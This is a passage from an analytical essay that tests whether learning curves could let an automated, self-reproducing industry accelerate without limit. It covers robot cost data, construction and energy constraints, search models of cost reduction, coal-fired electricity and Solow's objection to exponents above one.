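Without learning, ten doublings would take ten years. Even slow learning saves several years, but the extreme speeds come only after many more doublings.

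The inputs are weaker than the table of sectors suggests. Five of its rows count doublings of output, while the three from Bloom and co-authors count doublings of research. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge this in a footnote and assume that research on robots would double whenever the number of robots does. That may be reasonable, but it makes Moore's law look far more extreme than it would if measured by output, like the other products. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that 0.2 doublings per halving of cost would mean that cost falls by 97 percent with each doubling of output. The exponent that Lafond and colleagues measured for transistors, 0.849, implies 1.2 doublings per halving.

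Outside progress inflates many of the output figures, even though they look modest. If the first doubling takes one year, the wartime learning rates of 14, 7 and 4 percent, which allow for outside progress, put the date of infinity about 7, 14 and 25 years away. At 4 percent, growth would be hard to distinguish from an exponential for the first several doublings.

However, an automated industry that included most of the economy would produce much of its own "outside" progress, because a better alloy or a cheaper computer chip would come from another part of the same system. For such an industry, the economy-wide figure of three doublings may be a better guide than a learning rate for one product, provided that research grows as fast as the number of robots.

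The figure for robots themselves comes from ARK Invest, an investment firm that gives no raw data. If it is right, robots are already at the 50 percent threshold, and their growth would stay exponential without reinvestment. Davidson and Hadshar say they have no trustworthy data on this.

Goldman Sachs reported a recent fall in robot costs of 40 percent a year, against an earlier forecast of 15 to 20 percent. At 40 percent, cost halves every 16 months, so ARK's figure would require cumulative output to also double every 16 months. If it doubled every six months instead, which is possible for a new product, the learning rate would be only about 23 percent.

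Robots are also hard to count. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fewer than 100,000 humanoids have ever been made, but most of the robots in that estimate are social or companion robots rather than factory robots. The world's total stock of robots took six years to double, so combining its growth with the fall in humanoid prices would give an implausibly steep learning curve.

The quoted prices are also for different machines. Davidson and Hadshar put humanoids at $30,000 to $150,000. Binder quotes about $13,500 for Unitree's child-sized G1 and $20,000 for Tesla's full-size Optimus, but the Tesla figure is a reported target that no one has yet paid. Estimating a usable learning rate would require prices for robots of similar ability over several doublings of cumulative sales.

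### Robots are a small part of what has to be copied

A steep learning curve for robots might not matter much. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4 percent of output, compared with 19.5 percent for construction and 17.1 percent for machinery. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour day and night pays for itself in six weeks, but the buildings and machines it works with take far longer.

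With factories running around the clock, and ignoring mining costs and construction delays, Binder's model economy grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.79 a year, doubling every ten and a half months. If robots and computing cost nothing, the rate would rise only to 0.85. Even an infinitely steep learning curve for robots would therefore shorten the doubling time by less than a month.

For growth to keep accelerating, buildings, machinery and metals must also become cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar call this one of the big uncertainties in their calculation. With a learning rate of 5 percent for all physical capital, the rate Wright found for aircraft materials, the date of infinity would be 20 years after the start of a one-year doubling.

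Binder applied his method to US tables going back to 1947 and found that the maximum rate at which the economy could reproduce its own capital, assuming free labour, has more than halved since then. The rate fell over seventy years of accumulated production because companies kept buying more machinery to save on workers.

Cheap robot labour would remove the reason for that choice. Binder calculates that existing or historical methods, chosen to suit an automated economy, could reduce doubling times to between four and eight months. The changes include removing offices and other facilities that only people need, building less durable equipment and using some older, more labour-intensive processes. Most of this large gain can happen only once, so it does not establish a continuing learning rate.

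Computer chips could be an exception among the inputs because chip factories are so complex. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* had thought that doubling production of the most advanced chips might be the main bottleneck, but concluded it probably wouldn't prevent fairly fast growth. Binder's tables include chip-making, but industry averages may hide a few machines that are very hard to duplicate.

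### Plateaus and construction time

Learning curves can also flatten. In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, one reader gave the example of firewood, whose cost probably stayed about the same for hundreds of thousands of years until people mechanised logging. One of the paper's authors agreed that curves probably level off near the limits of a given technology, after which a new technology has to come from research.

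If cost has a floor, long-run growth with reinvestment is exponential, at the rate the lowest cost allows, whereas on a fixed budget it is linear. If the cost of the whole system could fall only tenfold, a one-year doubling time would shrink to about five weeks and stay there.

The same discussion considered whether superintelligent AI would learn more from each robot. The author expected a one-time gain. If AI learned ten times as much per robot, it might reach a given doubling time with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, but the slope of the curve would not change. The reader thought the slope could also steepen, since modern engineers can get a bridge right at the first attempt where earlier builders might have needed a thousand attempts. Evidence from human industry cannot settle whether the slope would change.

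Construction time is a more definite obstacle. As in Ord's argument about AI research, a fixed delay between investment and results rules out infinite growth at a finite date. Binder illustrates the effect with a simple economy in which new capital starts working only after a delay τ. If a is the growth rate without a delay, the actual rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

The delay hardly matters when it is short compared with the doubling time, but when the two are similar, making capital cheaper speeds growth only a little. The table applies the formula to an economy that would double every year without a delay, using a delay of three months. That corresponds to about six months of construction, since a builder uses the materials gradually. For comparison, Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

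| Fall in the cost of all capital | Doubling time without a delay | Doubling time with a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 14 months |
| 10-fold | 37 days | 80 days |
| 100-fold | 3.7 days | 30 days |
| 1,000-fold | 9 hours | 17 days |

A thousandfold fall in cost shortens the doubling time by a factor of only about 25. An industry would have to cut construction time as well as cost to reach the speeds in the earlier table. Smaller machines might help. One commenter on Binder's series calculated that machines a fifth of normal size could form an economy that doubles in about five weeks, although ovens and electric motors do not speed up in proportion when they shrink.

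Mines take longer still. A critic of *The Industrial Explosion* cited average times of more than ten years from exploration to a feasible project, nearly two years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction. An author replied that a three-year construction time need not mean a three-year doubling time. If robots double every year, each new round of mines can be eight times as large as the last, though this requires putting more of the robots to work on mining. The reply works for steady exponential growth, but if doublings keep getting shorter, each round of mines has to be larger than the last by a factor that keeps rising.

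### Materials, energy and land

Metals seem unlikely to stop the first few doublings. Binder estimates that as the best deposits ran down, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital per unit of output. Together with smaller increases for iron and other ores, this would lower the economy's growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. Oil is scarcer, and building enough capital for a fourfold expansion would use up most of the reserves. Switching to solar power with batteries at expected 2030 costs would cut growth from 0.79 to 0.45 a year, lengthening the doubling time from under 11 months to about a year and a half.

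Energy limits growth because power plants take energy to build. If a solar panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, a solar-powered economy can double every eight months at best. (The limit is shorter than a year because early panels help power the production of later ones.) One commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* cited figures of one to four years for current panels. Another replied that nothing in physics requires it to take that long.

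Binder's later analysis supports that reply. He designs a system of very thin panels meant to last one year instead of 25, with storage and transmission lines, and finds that it could generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. Once he includes the system's factories and supply-chain delays, the shortest doubling time is between about nine days and a month. The design relies on a type of panel that nobody yet makes at scale. It saves energy mainly by using less material, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum.

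Land sets the final limit for solar power on Earth. Davidson and Hadshar assume that robots could use 5 percent of incoming sunlight, or 10 petawatts, and that each robot would need 100 watts, the same as a human body. Binder estimates that panels covering all land would produce about 6 petawatts and that a robot would use about a kilowatt. The Earth could then support about 6 trillion robots, which is 26 doublings from today's number instead of the 30 that Davidson and Hadshar's figures allow.

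The energy system starts from a much larger base than the robots do. The world already uses about 18 terawatts, so energy use could grow only about 330-fold, or a little over eight doublings, before solar panels covered all land. If capital in general needs three doublings to halve in cost, that growth would cut its cost about sevenfold and reduce a one-year doubling time to seven and a half weeks. If it needs five, the doubling time would still be almost four months. Doubling times of hours come from assuming that costs across the whole industry can fall as far as those of a product that has barely gone on sale and has many more doublings ahead of it.

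Some materials would run short before the land did. Binder's solar design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts. Seawater could supply more iodine, and he thinks a design without caesium should be possible.

### The work and output that go to people

If some tasks still need people, the industry cannot reproduce all of its inputs, and its growth eventually depends on the size of the human workforce. Binder replies that people freed from other work could do these tasks. If one task in 20 needs a human, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, and by then AI would probably be able to do the rest. A 20-fold rise is just over four doublings. If the first doubling takes a year and cost halves every three to five doublings, the industry would have about three to three and a half years to automate the remaining tasks.

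People will also want to consume some of the output. *The Industrial Explosion* assumes full reinvestment in its estimates, as one author acknowledged in the comments, but people now consume about 80 percent of output. If that continued, every doubling would take five times as long, so a first doubling of one year would take five. Growth would still accelerate, because a constant share of output grows with the industry. Binder expects competition between countries and companies to push reinvestment much higher. He estimates a doubling time of 20 months if half of output is reinvested.

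Governments could also restrict automated industry. Binder argues that any country that allowed it would soon become much richer than those that did not, so a lasting ban would need almost universal agreement. That would be a strong incentive to allow it, but a forecast also needs an estimate of how likely AI is to become capable enough and how likely people are to choose to build such an economy. The person who shared Moorhouse's 2026 podcast interview with Binder on an online forum similarly objected that the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

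### How fast replication could become

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the fastest possible doubling time. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains and can double their population in days under ideal conditions. Davidson and Hadshar take this as evidence that very small machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

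They originally treated the biological figure as an upper bound on speed. When a reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, one of them agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term. The true limit could also be slower than the biological figure, since fruit flies cannot rebuild an economy.

Another commenter argued that animals grow quickly because they eat ready-made organic compounds, which takes about 1 megajoule of energy per kilogram, while industry uses about 100 to turn rock into machines. One of the authors offered duckweed, a water plant that makes its own food from sunlight, as a counterexample. The commenter gave its doubling time as 1.3 to 4.5 days but noted that it has a very simple structure and takes its raw materials from air and water. Duckweed shows that a solar-powered organism can reproduce within days, but it does so without smelting metal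 or assembling motors.

In Forethought's January 2026 podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discussed the case for weekly doubling times and why the argument for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason, from the growth equations, is that software on a fixed stock of chips needs an r above 1 to accelerate, whereas a self-reproducing industry needs only some learning. Doubling every week would still be faster than Binder's best solar design could manage once he allows for delays.

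## Why few technologies reach the threshold or stay above it

An industry that reinvests its own output can accelerate with very little learning, but a technology that people buy on a fixed budget needs an experience exponent b above 1 to do so. Measured values are seldom close to 1. Ferioli, Schoots and van der Zwaan (2009), in *Use and limitations of learning curves for energy technology policy*, fitted a bell curve to the 108 firm-level estimates that Dutton and Thomas collected. The average learning rate is 19 percent and the standard deviation is 8 points, so the 50 percent threshold (b = 1) lies almost four standard deviations above the average. Theories of what determines b suggest that it is usually low because improvements get harder to find as cost falls, and because the parts of a product that improve slowly come to make up most of its cost.

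### Cost as the best of many trials

Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, explained learning curves as the result of random search. Suppose engineers keep trying new ways to make a product and always keep the cheapest. Each new way is equally likely to cost any amount between $0 and $100. After t trials, the costs divide the range into t + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the cheapest costs $100/(t + 1) on average. That is $10 after 9 trials, $5 after 19 and $2.50 after 39.

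In the simplest search model, a successful trial halves the cost on average, but it also halves the chance that the next trial will succeed. Each halving of cost therefore takes about twice as many trials as the last. If the number of trials is proportional to cumulative output, b is exactly 1, which is the threshold.

Two complications change the exponent. One is how common cheap alternatives are. Suppose the share of alternatives that cost less than c is proportional to c^γ. After t trials, the lowest cost found will be near the value of c for which engineers should expect one of the t alternatives to cost less than c. This makes t × c^γ roughly constant, so b is 1/γ. A higher γ means cheap alternatives are rarer.

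The other complication is that changing one part of a product often affects other parts. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, model a product whose components each affect d components, including themselves. In each trial, engineers pick a component at random and draw new costs for every component it affects. They keep the change only if the total cost of those components falls.

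Suppose that γ is 1 and every component already costs a tenth of its original maximum. If a component affects only itself, a trial succeeds one time in 10. If it also affects three others, a trial succeeds about one time in 940, because all four new costs have to be low together. Once costs have halved again, the chances are one in 20 and one in 15,000. In general, halving the cost makes success 2^(γd) times rarer, which leads to

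b = 1/(γd)

The table gives b for several designs, with the learning rate in brackets.

| Difficulty of improving a component, γ | Affects only itself, d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 (94%) | 2 (75%) | 1 (50%) |
| 0.5 | 2 (75%) | 1 (50%) | 0.5 (29%) |
| 1 | 1 (50%) | 0.5 (29%) | 0.25 (16%) |
| 3 | 0.33 (21%) | 0.17 (11%) | 0.08 (6%) |

The formula doesn't include the total number of components, so a product with many components has the same long-run slope as one with few, if both have the same number of links per component. The product with more components does take longer to start improving.

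For b to exceed 1, γd must be below 1. Since d is at least 1, γ must be below 1 even in a perfectly modular design. This is demanding because alternatives must become more densely packed as their cost approaches zero. With a γ of 0.5, for example, 10 percent of alternatives cost less than 1 percent of the maximum. If the distribution of costs is smooth enough at zero for a power series to describe it there, γ is a whole number and b cannot exceed 1. Algorithms may be an exception, since two methods for the same computation can differ in cost by orders of magnitude, but nobody has measured γ for software or anything else.

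When some components affect more parts than others, the slowest one determines the long-run slope. McNerney and colleagues replace d with d*, which they call the design complexity. A component can improve when engineers change any part that affects it, so they find the smallest group through which each component can improve. The largest of these group sizes is d*. In one simulated seven-part product, six parts could improve through groups of one or two, but the seventh needed a group of four, and the long-run exponent was 0.25. Cost stayed flat for long periods, with an occasional large drop when the seventh part improved.

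The model assumes that engineers search at random, and it leaves out learning from earlier trials and changes in the links between parts. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises this family of models for ignoring the exchange between science and technology, which can create new alternatives. Muth assumed a fixed population of alternatives, so his theory predicts that cost reduction will eventually stop.

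Cumulative output is also an imperfect measure of the number of trials, and McNerney and colleagues note that investment, research spending or time might be a better one. If trials grew only as the square root of cumulative output, every exponent in the table would be half as large.

### When the slowest part takes over

Even if one part of a product has an exponent above 1, the product as a whole may not keep it for long. Suppose that total cost is the sum of several parts, each following its own learning curve. The slope of the total is then the average of the parts' exponents, weighted by their current shares of cost:

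b = share1 × b1 + share2 × b2 + …

The parts that improve fastest shrink fastest, so their weights fall.

The table describes a product with 90 percent of its cost in a part with an exponent of 1.3 and 10 percent in raw materials. The exponent for materials is Wright's figure from aircraft production, which Pueyo gives as 0.073. The last column shows how long the next doubling of cumulative output would take on a fixed budget if the first took one year.

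| Doublings so far | Cost, compared with the start | Materials' share of cost | Overall b | Next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 1.18 | 1 year |
| 1 | 46% | 21% | 1.05 | 0.97 years |
| 2 | 24% | 38% | 0.84 | 1.1 years |
| 3 | 15% | 59% | 0.58 | 1.5 years |
| 5 | 8.8% | 89% | 0.21 | 4 years |
| 10 | 6.0% | 99.8% | 0.08 | 91 years |

The overall exponent drops below 1 before the second doubling is complete. Only one doubling is faster than the one before it, by 3 percent. If the whole product had an exponent of 1.3, its cost after ten doublings would be about 0.01 percent of the starting value instead of 6 percent. The mixed product would stay above the threshold for all ten doublings only if materials initially accounted for less than a cent of a $100 product.

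Materials improve slowly partly because most products use only a small share of the world's supply. Ferioli and colleagues give the example of wind turbines, which add so little to the cumulative output of steel and aluminium that building more of them will hardly make either metal cheaper. Rotor blades have a much shorter production history and more room to improve. (Pueyo suggests another reason for Wright's low figure, which is that material costs may already have been close to a minimum.)

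A flattening slope can be hard to see in real data. Ferioli and colleagues calculated costs for a product in which 60 percent of the initial cost fell with output at an exponent of 0.3 and the rest stayed constant. A straight-line learning curve fitted these costs well over a thousandfold increase in output, with an R² (the share of variation the line explains) of 0.95. But by their formula, the slope fell from 0.18 to 0.05 over that range. A good fit to past prices is therefore weak evidence that a slope will last.

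### Coal-fired electricity

Coal power in the United States is an example of a technology limited by its slowest-improving part. According to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, the inflation-adjusted cost of a kilowatt-hour fell by 90 percent between 1902 and 1970, then rose by 57 percent by 2006.

More than half of the long fall in the cost of coal-fired electricity came from higher thermal efficiency, the share of the energy in coal that a plant turns into electricity. The earliest plants managed less than 3 percent. By the 1960s the average was about 33 percent, and it barely changed over the next four decades. Running plants for more hours of the year contributed another quarter of the fall. Construction costs dropped by a factor of 5.4, but this accounted for only 12 percent of the fall. It would have contributed much more if other improvements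 had not lowered the cost of electricity at the same time.

The price of coal had no long-run trend over about 130 years. While efficiency was rising, each kilowatt-hour needed less coal, so fuel costs fell anyway. Once efficiency levelled off, the price of coal largely determined fuel costs, which rose by 70 percent between 1970 and 1974 alone. Construction costs also doubled between 1970 and 1987, partly because new plants had to control pollution, which made them a different product.

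By the end of the data, fuel and capital each made up a little under half of the cost of coal-fired electricity. Even if power stations had cost nothing to build, the cost of electricity would therefore have fallen by less than half. The early industry had improved efficiency more than tenfold, but raising it from 33 to 43 percent would have cut fuel costs by only 23 percent. The paper concludes that the price of coal sets a "fluctuating floor" on the cost of coal power.

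### How long a floor leaves for acceleration

A cost floor is the extreme case of a slow part, with an exponent of zero. On a fixed budget, growth stops accelerating well before cost reaches the floor. The table shows how many doublings pass before this happens.

| Floor, as a share of starting cost | Doublings if the rest has b = 1.3 | Doublings if the rest has b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
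| 1% | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.01% | 8.9 | 6.6 |
| 0.0001% | 14 | 10 |

With an exponent of 1.3, making the floor ten times lower allows only about 2.6 more doublings. A steeper learning curve usually allows fewer doublings, because cost gets close to the floor sooner.

Some costs rise with output instead of levelling off. Ferioli and colleagues point out that better ways of finding oil have not led to matching falls in its price, because the cheapest deposits run out. Wind power gets more expensive if developers use up the windiest sites. Markets can also saturate, after which manufacturers only replace worn-out units and cumulative output takes much longer to double.

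Pueyo expects that automated design could one day make innovation superexponential, but only until cost reaches its physical limit.

### Solow's objection

The economist Robert Solow raised a more general objection to exponents at or above 1. In *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994), he criticised models of economic growth in which output rises in exact proportion to capital, which can include skills and knowledge. He asked what would happen if output rose slightly faster than capital.

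Let K be the capital stock, let output be K^(1+h), and suppose that people invest a constant share s of output. Then

dK/dt = s × K^(1+h)

This is the fixed-budget equation with 1 + h in place of b. Capital and output become infinite after 1/(sh) years times the initial ratio of capital to output, which Solow took to be about one. He chose h = 0.05, which means that 20 percent more capital produces a little over 21 percent more output. The difference from exact proportionality might be too small to detect. If people invest 10 percent of output (s = 0.1), a country like France or Germany would reach infinite output in about 200 years.

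Solow said that nobody should take the predicted date of infinite output literally. His point was that these models need an exponent of exactly 1. If it is slightly lower, investment alone cannot sustain growth, and if it is slightly higher, output becomes infinite within a few centuries. To delay that date by a million years, the exponent would still have to be practically 1, with an excess, h, of about 0.00001.

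On a learning curve, too, a technology with a learning rate of 52 percent, whose cumulative output initially grows by 10 percent a year, would reach infinite cumulative output after about 200 years on a fixed budget. Solow's argument is a strong reason to doubt that any technology stays above the threshold permanently, or stays exactly at it.

A technology's exponent b can stay above 1 for a while and then fall. Suppose that cumulative output starts out growing by 10 percent a year and that b is 1.3 for five doublings, then drops to 0.32, an ordinary learning rate of 20 percent. On a fixed budget, the five doublings take about 21 years, and growth speeds up to 28 percent a year. Growth then slows, and falls below 10 percent again about nine and a half years later. Cumulative output stays finite, but unit cost has fallen 90-fold by the end of the fast period. With a learning rate of 20 percent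 throughout, the same five doublings would have taken 140 years.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) takes a similar view of AI and the whole economy. It criticises forecasts of explosive growth for relying on the kind of exponent that Solow distrusted, but still expects AI to raise growth temporarily, and possibly dramatically. It also argues that increasing returns in one business may not extend to the economy. A pizzeria might get more productive with every pizza it makes until its customers tire of pizza and buy hamburgers. Ideas for making pizza do not necessarily help anyone make hamburgers.

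### What makes a steep slope more likely

In the search model, modular designs improve fastest because engineers can change one part without disturbing the others. Haas (2022) likewise compared energy technologies and concluded that modularity and homogeneity (making many units of the same kind) are essential for high learning rates. But his main example, photovoltaics, is well below the threshold, so these traits are not enough to reach it.

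Under the mixed-cost formula, products with little material in each unit are more likely to reach the threshold. Solar panels contain glass, metal and silicon, and a robot or a power station contains far more material for its price than a memory chip does. A product can also escape the limit for a time if each unit keeps getting smaller. If the material needed per unit halves with every doubling of cumulative output, the exponent for materials rises from 0.073 to 1.073, and materials no longer hold back the total. This miniaturisation probably explains much of why disks and transistors came so close to the threshold. It works for storing and processing information because a smaller bit is as useful as a larger one. Solar panels and houses can't shrink in the same way, because a panel needs enough area to collect sunlight and a house has to be large enough to live in.

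Software needs no material for each copy, although every use takes some computation, and nobody knows how much more efficient it can become.

A technology may also improve faster if people use it to improve itself, as engineers do when they design chips on computers. Suppose that the units already in use run the trials, so the number of trials per year is proportional to the number of units. Let a be the exponent that relates cost to trials, which is 1/(γd*) in the search model. On a fixed budget, the exponent that relates cost to cumulative output then tends towards

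b = 2a/(1 + a)

If a is one third, b is 0.5, and the learning rate rises from 21 to 29 percent. But b exceeds 1 only if a does. Using a technology to improve itself can therefore bring it closer to the threshold, but on a fixed budget it cannot cross unless trials alone already lower cost quickly enough.
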